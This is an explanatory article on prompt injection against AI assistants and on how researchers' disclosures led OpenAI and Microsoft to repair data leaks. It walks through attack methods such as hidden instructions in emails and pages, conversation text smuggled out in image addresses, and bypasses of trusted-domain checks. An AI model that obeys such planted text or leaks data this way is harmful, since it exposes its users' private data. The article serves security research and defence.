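# How independent researchers shaped the security practices of AI companies

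## Prompt injection, data theft and how security flaws are reported

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell assistants that run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many of these assistants also read web pages, open a user's email or run code. Since 2022, independent researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger can take over such an assistant by placing text where it will read it, and can then use it to steal the user's data. The researchers usually tell the company privately, wait for a fix and then publish. It is hard to judge how much their reports have changed the products without knowing why this flaw is difficult to fix and what normally happens to a security report.

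### Why a model cannot reliably tell an instruction from a document

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) illustrated it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* with a translation service. The developer writes an instruction to translate whatever follows into French, adds the customer's text and sends both to the model as one string. When the customer's text contained an instruction to ignore the developer's and print a taunt, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, printed the taunt, even when the developer had included a warning that the text might contain tricks.

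Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that keep their records in a database. A vulnerable site builds each database command by inserting whatever a visitor types into a template. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then make the database run it, and perhaps delete or reveal every record. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The site sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine doesn't have to recognise attacks, because it treats whatever fills the blank as a value and never runs it.

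Willison hoped OpenAI would offer something similar, with one slot for the instruction and others for the data. OpenAI already had a text-editing model with separate slots, but text in the data slot could still hijack it. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post calling such a fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

In December 2025, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C explained why prompt injection is hard to prevent, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A database processes commands and values separately. A language model receives the instruction and the document as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes the most likely next token from all of them. Any markers a developer puts around the untrusted text are tokens too. Companies can train a model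 to prefer the developer's instructions, label the outside text, or run a second program that looks for attacks, and David C accepts that such measures make injection harder. But an attacker can rephrase without limit, so a list of forbidden phrases achieves little, and a detector that is itself a language model can be fooled in the same way. Willison's 2022 post includes an example in which the hostile text also included an instruction for the detector to report that all was well, and the detector did so.

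David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but for language models David C advises developers to assume that the confusion will happen, limit what a confused model can do, and drop the project if the remaining risk is too high. This is a judgement about present designs, not a proof that no fix exists. Johann Rehberger likewise wrote in *Trust No AI* (2024) that injection "currently" has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time.

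A company that receives a report of prompt injection has no faulty line of code to correct. It can usually offer a mitigation, which makes the attack harder or less harmful but leaves the cause in place. This is one reason for the long dispute over whether injection by itself counts as a vulnerability.

Prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak, in which users deliberately try to make a model break its content rules. The victim of an injection may have asked only for a summary. Willison has complained that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a problem of embarrassing chatbot answers and leave their users exposed.

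### The injected text and the way out

To steal data, an attacker must both confuse the model and move private data out of the system, a step called exfiltration. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says that an agent (an AI system that acts through tools) has the "lethal trifecta" if it can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. An agent with all three is open to theft by anyone who can give it text to read.

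Suppose an assistant can read and send a person's email. A stranger sends that person a message asking the assistant to forward any password-reset emails to the stranger. When the person asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest and may forward the reset emails.

The company could then change the product so that it sends nothing until the user has seen and approved the draft. This prevents the theft if users read what they approve, but it doesn't make the injection itself any less effective. The assistant still reads the stranger's message and may still follow its instructions. It may draft the forwarding email and submit it for approval, leave an important message out of the summary, or tell the user to call a fraudster's phone number.

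Companies have mostly fixed these flaws by blocking the routes through which data escapes. Rehberger, who has reported such flaws to most of the large AI companies, listed these routes and how vendors blocked them. An application may load an outside image whose web address contains the stolen text, which is how the best-known ChatGPT leak worked. It may fetch a preview of a link, or show a link for the user to click; Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant Q. The model may also send data out by calling a tool. After Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT steal a user's email through a plugin from the automation company Zapier, users were asked to confirm before the plugin sent anything. Willison, who had counted more than a dozen affected products by June 2025, says that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by preventing data from getting out.

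These repairs protect people, but the same researchers keep coming back because each new feature tends to bring another tool that can make web requests, and any such tool could let data out. Some attacks also cause harm without sending data anywhere. In June 2023 Rehberger reported to Google that text hidden in a document could make the AI features of Google Docs produce a scam message for the reader. At the end of 2024 Rehberger still listed the report as unresolved.

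### How the flaw came to light

The earliest known report of prompt injection was a private one to OpenAI from Preamble, a company that sells AI safety products. Jon Cefalu of Preamble had found that injected commands could derail GPT-3 when it was sorting text into categories. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company first emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May.

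Preamble described the attack in an academic preprint in early September, but it became widely known only after Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter on 11 September. Willison named the problem the next day. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work, and people soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president. Preamble published its correspondence on 22 September, 142 days after the first email. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), Cefalu explained that the attack was by then in the news and people had used it in the wild.

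The evidence that Preamble found the flaw first comes largely from Preamble itself, but others accept the claim. Jose Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, credits Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI, and Rehberger names Preamble as the team that discovered the flaw. There is little sign that the private report achieved anything. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* concedes that GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix, so the flaw was still there when other people came across it. Secrecy had allowed time for a repair, but nobody knew how to make one. On 16 September Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to defeat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

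In these first cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that the system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The researchers worked at Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center and the firm sequire technology. Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page the user had open, and the team found that text on the page could steer the assistant even when the user could not see that text. They tried other attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built with GPT-4. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program, and warned that an attacker could make email assistants collect private data or pass the injection from inbox to inbox like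 a worm. In early 2023 some of these warnings were predictions about products that companies had only just announced.

### What happens to an ordinary report

Software companies had established ways of handling outsiders' vulnerability reports long before researchers began reporting flaws in AI systems. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

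A researcher reports a flaw to the company, or to an outside coordinator if the company is hard to reach. The report is then triaged as valid, invalid, duplicate or out of scope, a task many companies leave to a contractor. A valid report gets a severity rating, commonly a score out of 10, where 7 or more means high or critical. The rating affects how soon engineers start on a fix and, if the company runs a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports), how much the researcher earns. The engineers build and test the fix, and the researcher may check it. The company then issues an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and tells users what to do. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track it. The researcher publishes the details, and customers install the update.

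In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, the agencies warn that customer-support staff may overlook, undervalue or accidentally disclose a vulnerability report. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that the agencies also want companies to avoid blanket secrecy agreements, tell researchers in advance how long they must keep a flaw confidential and what credit to expect, and publish advisories that anyone can read without logging in.

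AI assistants only partly fit this scheme. A chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the company can fix it overnight and customers have nothing to install. This is good for security, but it gives the company much less practical reason to issue an advisory or a CVE, which would leave a public record of what was fixed and who prompted the fix.

Disclosure deadlines exist because a company that faces no publication date can ignore a report. The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives every vendor. Willis (2025) describes the rule as "90+30": if the vendor ships a fix within the 90 days, the team withholds the details for another 30 so that people can install it. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team may add 14 days when a fix is nearly ready, and it cuts the 90 days to seven when attackers are already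 using the flaw. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details.

The Zero Day Initiative, which TechTarget describes as a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, the initiative may publish an advisory 15 business days after first contact if the vendor never responds. If a vendor responds but provides neither a fix nor a reasonable explanation within 120 days, the initiative publishes a limited advisory with advice for users. A vendor whose first patch was faulty has 30 to 90 days to produce another, depending on how dangerous the flaw is.

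In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 of the programme's 14,738 advisories and measured the time from report to release for the cases that vendors fixed. The yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases over six weeks, too few to establish a trend.

The Zero Day Initiative's advisories are an imperfect baseline because they are not specific to AI products. Their medians are also close to the 120-day limit, which suggests that many vendors time their fixes to the deadline. A company that controls its own updates can fix flaws much faster. Lbath and colleagues found that Google took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders. An AI company that takes 100 days to repair a hosted chatbot is therefore about as quick as the typical vendor in the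 Zero Day Initiative's record, but slower than Google is with Chrome.

The medians also leave out flaws that nobody fixed. There can be few of these among carefully prepared reports. Vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 by February 2022. In August 2025, Rehberger published a flaw in an AI tool nearly every day, and Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann* that "an alarming number" were still open after 90 or 120 days. Willison thought that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful.

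### Who is independent, and what would show influence

An independent researcher is someone who tests a product without being its maker's employee or contractor. Rehberger, the academics around Greshake and firms like Preamble all fit this definition. Bounty hunters do too, because the company pays them for results it did not commission. A specialist whom OpenAI hires to attack a model before release is not independent, however frank the findings. Independence also depends on whose product is being tested, so Project Zero's staff are independent when they examine Apple's software but not when they examine Google's. Independent researchers can still benefit from their findings. Preamble sells protection against the kind of flaw it reported, and researchers build careers on what they publish.

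It is harder to show that independent researchers changed a company's conduct than to show that they were right. The most common evidence is timing. If a company leaves a data leak open for months and fixes it a week after a researcher publishes a report, the report probably influenced the fix. But engineers may already have been working on it, or someone else inside or outside the company may have reported the leak earlier, and few outsiders can tell.

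An acknowledgement, such as a credit in an advisory, a bounty payment or a citation in a technical document, is better evidence of influence. David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre links to Willison's and Preamble's 2022 posts and thanks Rehberger for discussions, which shows that these outsiders informed British government advice. Companies do not always give such credit, so a fix without one may still be entirely due to the person who reported the flaw.

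Design changes matter most because they remain useful after a single flaw is fixed. After the plugin thefts, OpenAI replaced plugins with a successor that lets developers mark an action as consequential, which requires ChatGPT to ask the user before taking it. This is similar enough to the remedy for the Zapier flaw to suggest a connection, but asking users to confirm risky steps is a long-standing practice in software, and OpenAI might have adopted it independently. The case for influence is strong when a company names the outside work and then builds what it called for.

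## One data leak in ChatGPT, from first report to published defence

The best-known leak in ChatGPT let a stranger copy a private conversation by making the assistant display a picture. Two researchers found it separately in spring 2023. OpenAI first declined to change anything, added a partial check that December, and published an account of its full defence in January 2026. The sequence is unusually easy to date because Johann Rehberger, one of the two researchers, kept retesting ChatGPT and writing about it on the blog Embrace The Red. Most of the dates before 2026 therefore come from Rehberger, who made the complaint about the leak.

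### How a picture can carry a conversation away

ChatGPT writes its replies in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and pictures. When a reply contains a reference to a picture, the user's browser fetches the picture by sending its full address to the server that hosts it. The address can include extra text after the file name, which websites often use to pass along information such as a search term. Servers commonly log every address that visitors request.

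An attacker who has injected instructions into a conversation can therefore make the model write an image reference whose address contains part of that conversation. The user's browser requests the image from the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the stolen text in the server's log. The user doesn't have to click on anything and may see nothing, because the image can be a single transparent pixel. Even a model with no web access can leak data this way, because the browser makes the connection.

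OpenAI could not reliably prevent the injection, but it could do something about the pictures, since its own software decides which ones to fetch.

### Two discoveries and two companies' answers

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer at the firm Netograph, found the leak at the end of March 2023. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack that began on a hostile website, which altered any text a visitor copied. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, hidden instructions went with it. These could make ChatGPT add an invisible picture to every later reply in the chat, each one carrying the user's latest message. The attack worked erratically. Samoilenko could extract earlier messages and code fairly easily, but found passwords very difficult to get. Samoilenko called the method a set of tricks that exploited no vulnerability, but still thought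 that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown pictures at all.

Rehberger found the same leak a few days after Samoilenko and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI was then introducing plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services, including some that read web pages. Rehberger warned the company that with plugins an attacker would no longer need the user to paste anything, because the hostile text could be on a web page that ChatGPT read. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied after some discussion that displaying pictures was a feature and that it planned no changes. The exchange took place by email because OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger later recalled "little traction or appetite" for a fix.

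The method became public soon after the private report. On 14 April, five days after Rehberger's email, Willison (2023) told readers about Samoilenko's article in a post titled *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. OpenAI left the leak open even though anyone could now read about it.

Microsoft received the same report a day before OpenAI did. Its Bing Chat also displayed Markdown pictures, and Rehberger had shown that a comment or an advertisement on a web page was enough to steal other text from that page. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger wrote to Microsoft's security team on 8 April, and the team acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had been fixed. Rehberger's 2026 post dates the fix to May. Both dates could be right if Microsoft changed the site some weeks before telling Rehberger.

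Microsoft's fix used a Content Security Policy, a standard web feature. The site sends the browser a list of addresses from which it may load images, and the browser refuses all others, whatever the model has written. Microsoft's list contained a handful of its own Bing addresses. Anyone can inspect such a policy. Rehberger confirmed that the old attacks no longer worked. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that Google and Anthropic also fixed similar flaws in their chatbots that year.

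OpenAI could have copied Microsoft's repair, so the difficulty of preventing prompt injection doesn't explain its refusal. OpenAI may have considered the danger remote because many ChatGPT users still had to paste the hostile text themselves, while Bing Chat could already read the page a user had open. That would have been reasonable for a few weeks at most, given what Rehberger had told the company about plugins.

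### A partial check in December 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI announced that paying customers could build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Rehberger built one named The Thief, which offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked the player for an email address and a password, and sent both to an outside server. Rehberger published an account of it on 12 December. OpenAI began rolling out a fix soon afterwards, SecurityWeek reported.

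Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* dates the change more narrowly. Rehberger had stolen a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration and found the new protection in place the next day. It was certainly there by 21 December, when Willison (2023) discussed it in a piece with the same title.

Rehberger found that the web version of ChatGPT now sent the address of each picture to an OpenAI service called url_safe before loading it. If the service marked the address unsafe, the browser did not fetch the picture. Unlike Microsoft's short list, this allowed ChatGPT to keep displaying pictures from other people's websites. It also gave OpenAI a central record it could search for attacks.

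But OpenAI did not say what rules url_safe used to approve addresses. Rehberger tried 36 nearly identical addresses and got nine of the pictures to load, but could not tell why those had passed. Small amounts of text could still get out. The check also had to be built into each app separately, and the iPhone app didn't have it, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger suggested running the check on OpenAI's servers so that it would cover every app, limiting the number of pictures in a reply, and publishing the rules. Willison called the solution "half-baked" and expected a creative attacker to get around it.

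### Known gaps and a second repair

In October 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI several ways to bypass url_safe. Some still worked in August 2025, when Rehberger published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, the first post in Embrace The Red's series that month on flaws in AI tools.

The main weakness was that url_safe trusted whole domains. One trusted domain belonged to a cloud service that rents storage to the public and lets customers see requests for their files. An attacker could therefore control an address that OpenAI considered safe. Rehberger had also found a second trusted domain with readable logs.

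ChatGPT had meanwhile become a more rewarding target because OpenAI had given it a memory and access to a user's recent chats. A single hijacked conversation could now expose earlier ones. Rehberger asked OpenAI about the status of the fix several times in the month before publication and received no update. Rehberger's post omitted the text of the injection. It repeated the earlier advice to OpenAI to trust fewer sites, publish the list of trusted sites and let business customers set their own.

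OpenAI tightened the check at around the same time. Rehberger later wrote that the changes stopped the attacks from the August series and those presented at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. Publication may not have forced OpenAI to act, because OpenAI was evidently already reworking the check. Rehberger had noticed before publishing that url_safe was no longer visible in the part of ChatGPT that runs in the browser.

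### The rule OpenAI published in 2026

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI described its new defence in a technical paper and a shorter post, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. By then the problem was no longer limited to pictures, because ChatGPT could also open web pages and follow links on a user's behalf, and each request sent an address to somebody's server.

In the post, OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying only on a list of trusted sites. Many respectable sites have links that redirect to other sites, so an attacker can use a trusted address to send the visitor to a hostile one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI decided to check the exact address instead of the site.

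The system relies on a crawler, a program that browses the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or picture, the system looks for its exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.

A URL that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If a hijacked assistant tries to load a picture from a URL that ends with the user's home address, the crawler has almost certainly never seen that URL, because nobody had a reason to publish it before the conversation. This is true whether the site is famous or obscure.

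ChatGPT applies a different rule to links supplied by the user. Rehberger believes it treats an address as safe for the rest of the chat if the user typed or pasted it into a message. This makes sense for ordinary use, because someone who asks for a summary of an unlisted page has already chosen to visit it. But users remain responsible for what they paste, as they were in Samoilenko's original attack.

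OpenAI treats every other address as unverified. The system may have the agent look for another source, or it may show the user the address with a warning that the link could contain information from the conversation. The user then decides whether to open the link. A user who opens it without reading the warning can still leak the data.

OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL. It doesn't make web pages truthful or stop their text from hijacking the model. Rehberger considered it a significant improvement, though not a complete solution.

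Some information can still get through, because the agent's choice of address can encode it. If an agent may request any one of N permitted addresses, each request can carry at most log2 N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With N = 1,000, the limit is about 10 bits. At roughly five bits for each letter or digit, a 200-character summary of a conversation would need about 100 requests, whereas in the original leak a single picture address could carry the whole summary. Permitting a million addresses would raise the limit to only about 20 bits per request.

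The rule therefore protects long texts much better than short secrets. A six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits, as do the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about someone's health. Rehberger had shown a slow leak of this general type in 2023 and says OpenAI acknowledges it in the paper. He proposed that ChatGPT should not contact the same address twice in one session, or should reuse a stored copy for a few minutes, but he had not tested whether OpenAI already did this.

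How well an exact-address rule works also depends on its exceptions. Anthropic had a similar rule for its assistant Claude, and in July 2026 Willison (2026) described a hole that Ayush Paul had found in it.

### How long the repairs took

| Step | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft fixes Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | by 15 June 2023 | at most 68 days |
| OpenAI adds url_safe to the web version | 9 April 2023 | 12–21 December 2023 | 247–256 days |
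| OpenAI closes reported gaps in url_safe | October 2024 | around August 2025 | about 10 months |
| OpenAI publishes the exact-address rule | 9 April 2023 | 28 January 2026 | 1,025 days |

Microsoft's 68 days were well within the usual 90- and 120-day deadlines for ordinary software. OpenAI took more than twice the 120-day deadline to produce a partial fix for one version of its product, and it missed both deadlines again for the gaps reported in 2024. OpenAI compares even less well with Google, which can also update its product directly and whose recent median for Chrome was roughly 40 days.

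The figure of 1,025 days needs more caution because that period includes two earlier repairs and much new engineering, and OpenAI was probably using parts of the new design well before January 2026. The figure measures how long the public waited for an explanation of which addresses ChatGPT would trust, something Rehberger had requested in December 2023.

The first delay also has an unusual cause. OpenAI had classified the behaviour as intended, so for much of 2023 it may not have been working on a fix. Vendors that take 100 days to fix a problem have generally accepted that it needs fixing.

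### Whether the lesson spread inside OpenAI

Rehberger's remaining worry in 2026 was that some OpenAI developers might not know about the new protection or might fail to use it. Other researchers had already given some reason for concern. The security firm PromptArmor, for example, had found the same picture leak on the page where OpenAI's business customers read their applications' activity logs.

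Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, was a more thorough test. The Hacker News (2025) credits the seven findings to Moshe Bernstein and Liv Matan. They learned that ChatGPT passed much of its browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. This was a sensible precaution, because an attacker who hijacked SearchGPT through a hostile page would find nothing private to steal.

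The precaution failed because ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers. Text in a blog's comment section could make SearchGPT include new instructions in its summary, and ChatGPT then followed them as part of the conversation. The researchers also found a way to store such instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so the leak would continue in later chats.

To get the data out, Tenable's researchers bypassed url_safe through another trusted domain. The check always approved links to Microsoft's search engine Bing, but Bing's result links forward visitors to other websites. Rehberger had reported the danger of trusting whole domains a year before Tenable published. By the time Tenable ran its tests, OpenAI had either not corrected the general mistake or had corrected it only for the domains Rehberger named. Tenable did most of the work on the older GPT-4o model and doesn't say which tests came after the August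 changes, so it is hard to tell how much of this those changes had already fixed. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws with Tenable's help. Several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.

In September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware reported another attack to OpenAI. The attack, called ZombieAgent, used ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a main version in which a hostile email made ChatGPT send data out through OpenAI's own servers before the user saw anything. A weaker version used pictures in the browser. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the fix to mid-December, about three months after the report, which is close to the norm for ordinary software.

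OpenAI had already restricted links after an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, but ZombieAgent got past the restriction. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a public index or the user had supplied it. This is very close to the rule OpenAI published six weeks later. Radware's report may have led OpenAI to extend that rule to email, but the company could equally have been preparing the extension already.

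Check Point, another security firm, found a different way to get data out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment that is supposed to have no direct connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that one malicious prompt could make this environment send out messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge. The data travelled in the requests computers make to look up website names. The url_safe check on pictures and links could not have stopped the leak, because the code environment did not use it.

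OpenAI fully deployed a fix on 20 February 2026. But Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Check Point it had already identified the underlying problem internally. If so, OpenAI's own staff had begun to look for leaks that outsiders had not shown them, and they might have fixed this one without Check Point.

OpenAI extended the link protection, now called Safe Url, to its browser Atlas and its research agent Deep Research, according to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026). Small applications that ChatGPT writes and displays run in a sandbox, a restricted area of the page meant to detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent. Some outside evidence suggests that these protections help. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), attacks that leaked data in up to 100% of trials on a model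 reached through its programming interface failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, though the study could not determine why.

In May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), Permiso Security found that ChatGPT still automatically fetched pictures from pages it had summarised and presented those pages' links as its own live links. OpenAI's rule permits pictures whose addresses were already public, so the new check had not necessarily failed. Permiso warned mainly about phishing, which the rule was not meant to prevent.

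The sandbox failed twice. Check Point found that pop-up windows from a page preview could escape both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode, an optional setting OpenAI had introduced in June to restrict outgoing requests for users who want stronger protection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) then showed that an attacker could use a shared ChatGPT conversation to take over the account of a signed-in user who opened it, again through the preview feature.

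OpenAI handled this last report very differently from Rehberger's in 2023. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), Goyal's team at Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October and fixed it on 26 October. Eight days is fast by any of the standards above. However, Goyal had found a conventional website flaw that ran the attacker's code in a victim's account, which any security team would recognise as urgent. The 2023 leak depended on misleading the model and on a picture that ChatGPT was supposed to display, so the quicker response in 2026 doesn't prove that OpenAI had become more receptive to reports of prompt injection.

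Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, notes that the stolen data could leave by a familiar route, a picture reference. OpenAI checked the addresses the model wrote, whereas Microsoft's 2023 policy made the browser refuse pictures from unknown sources, regardless of what had requested them. A policy as strict as Microsoft's should have blocked this route, although an attacker who can run code inside someone's account has other options.

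### What caused the repairs

The dated record shows that OpenAI knew about the leak for at least eight months before it took any visible action. In April 2023 the company called the behaviour a feature, but by 2026 it was describing the same behaviour as a class of attack.

The public record is consistent with several explanations for why OpenAI changed its mind. The December 2023 fix came within nine days of Rehberger's post about The Thief, after months without a fix, and the post may well have raised its priority. The live demonstration on the eve of the fix was almost certainly not the reason, since OpenAI needed time to build a new service and change the website. Engineers could have started work after the April report, after the announcement of GPTs in November or for some internal reason.

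The published design is somewhat better evidence that outside research influenced OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected lists of trusted sites partly because those sites can redirect to others, a technique Tenable had used against url_safe. OpenAI also explained how it decides which addresses are safe, as Rehberger had asked it to. Its January post doesn't credit Rehberger, Samoilenko or Tenable. The March post cites a 2023 article by Rehberger, though on injected instructions in general, and reproduces an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025. These citations show that the engineers responsible for the defence read outside work, but not that OpenAI would have left the leak open without it. Once ChatGPT was opening links by itself, OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to control where those links went.

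Microsoft is the closest comparison. Rehberger reported essentially the same flaw to Microsoft and OpenAI within a day of each other, and Microsoft fixed it in about two months while OpenAI declined to. The report was therefore not enough by itself to produce a fix, and the company's decision about it mattered at least as much. In OpenAI's case, it took several more public demonstrations, new and riskier features, or both to change that decision. Internal records of when OpenAI's engineers began work on url_safe, and why, could show which explanation is right, but neither of the company's 2026 posts gives that history.

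## Repeated leaks and repairs in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft repaired Bing Chat fairly quickly in 2023, as one would expect. The company had taken part in the CVE programme since it began in 1999, and its Security Response Center had long dealt with outsiders who found flaws in Windows and Office. If that experience carried over to AI products, Microsoft should have handled later reports promptly and looked for related flaws each time it fixed one.

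Most of the later reports concern Copilot, the name Microsoft gives its AI assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for employers, answers an employee's questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. A stranger can get it to read text by sending the employee an email. Copilot Personal is the consumer version.

### An email hidden in a link

On 17 January 2024, Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot could write invisible characters that a computer can still read. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the rating would be wrong if an attacker combined this trick with others, and got no answer.

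On 10 February Rehberger sent a second report that did combine them. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how a hostile email or shared document made Copilot search the victim's mailbox for other messages without asking. Copilot then displayed an ordinary-looking link to the attacker's server that contained the hidden text of those messages. If the victim clicked the link, the text went to the attacker. Rehberger's demonstrations stole sales figures and login codes.

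Output cleaning had failed, because Copilot displayed both the invisible characters and links to unknown sites. Microsoft opened a case within three days and in April asked for time until the end of May, so Rehberger left the attack out of a conference talk. By 2 July the attack no longer worked. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying such links, but Microsoft didn't answer when Rehberger asked how the fix worked. Rehberger had also advised Microsoft not to let Copilot start new searches automatically, since an injection could use them to collect more private data. That part of the attack still worked in late 2025.

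Microsoft was working on more general defences at the same time. On 28 March 2024 it announced two for developers who build on its AI services (Zarfati, 2024). Prompt Shields is a classifier that looks for hostile text, and Spotlighting labels text from outside sources.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions. It would then put private data into the address of a picture, which the victim's browser would load. The victim didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing a long email with sections on many routine office subjects.

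Three layers of defence stood in the way, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how each failed:

- Microsoft's classifier missed the email because it read like a request to an employee and never mentioned an AI.
- The cleaning of output removed outside links and pictures written in the usual Markdown notation, but missed another notation that Markdown also allows.
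- The list of trusted addresses, a Content Security Policy like the one that had protected Bing Chat, included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request.

The browser applied the trusted list correctly and contacted only Microsoft, but Microsoft's server then passed the stolen data to the attacker. Aim Labs had found a SharePoint service that could do the same, though the victim first had to accept an invitation. Bing Chat's list had been short, but the one Ravia published for Microsoft 365 Copilot had about thirty entries, many covering whole families of sites.

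Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April 2025, the full fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. They overstate EchoLeak's novelty by calling it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in use. Samoilenko and Rehberger had demonstrated such thefts in 2023, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak on a real victim. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs makes the narrower, more defensible claim that in earlier attacks the user generally had to direct the assistant to the hostile material, or the attacker could steal only certain data.

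### Why the CVE mattered

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE identifier, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to take any action.

A few years earlier, there would probably have been no such entry. Cloud companies used to publish nothing about a flaw in their own services unless customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) ended that practice for critical flaws, which would now receive a CVE even when Microsoft had already fixed the flaw itself. The CVE programme had just changed its rules to encourage companies to record any flaw that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers need to act.

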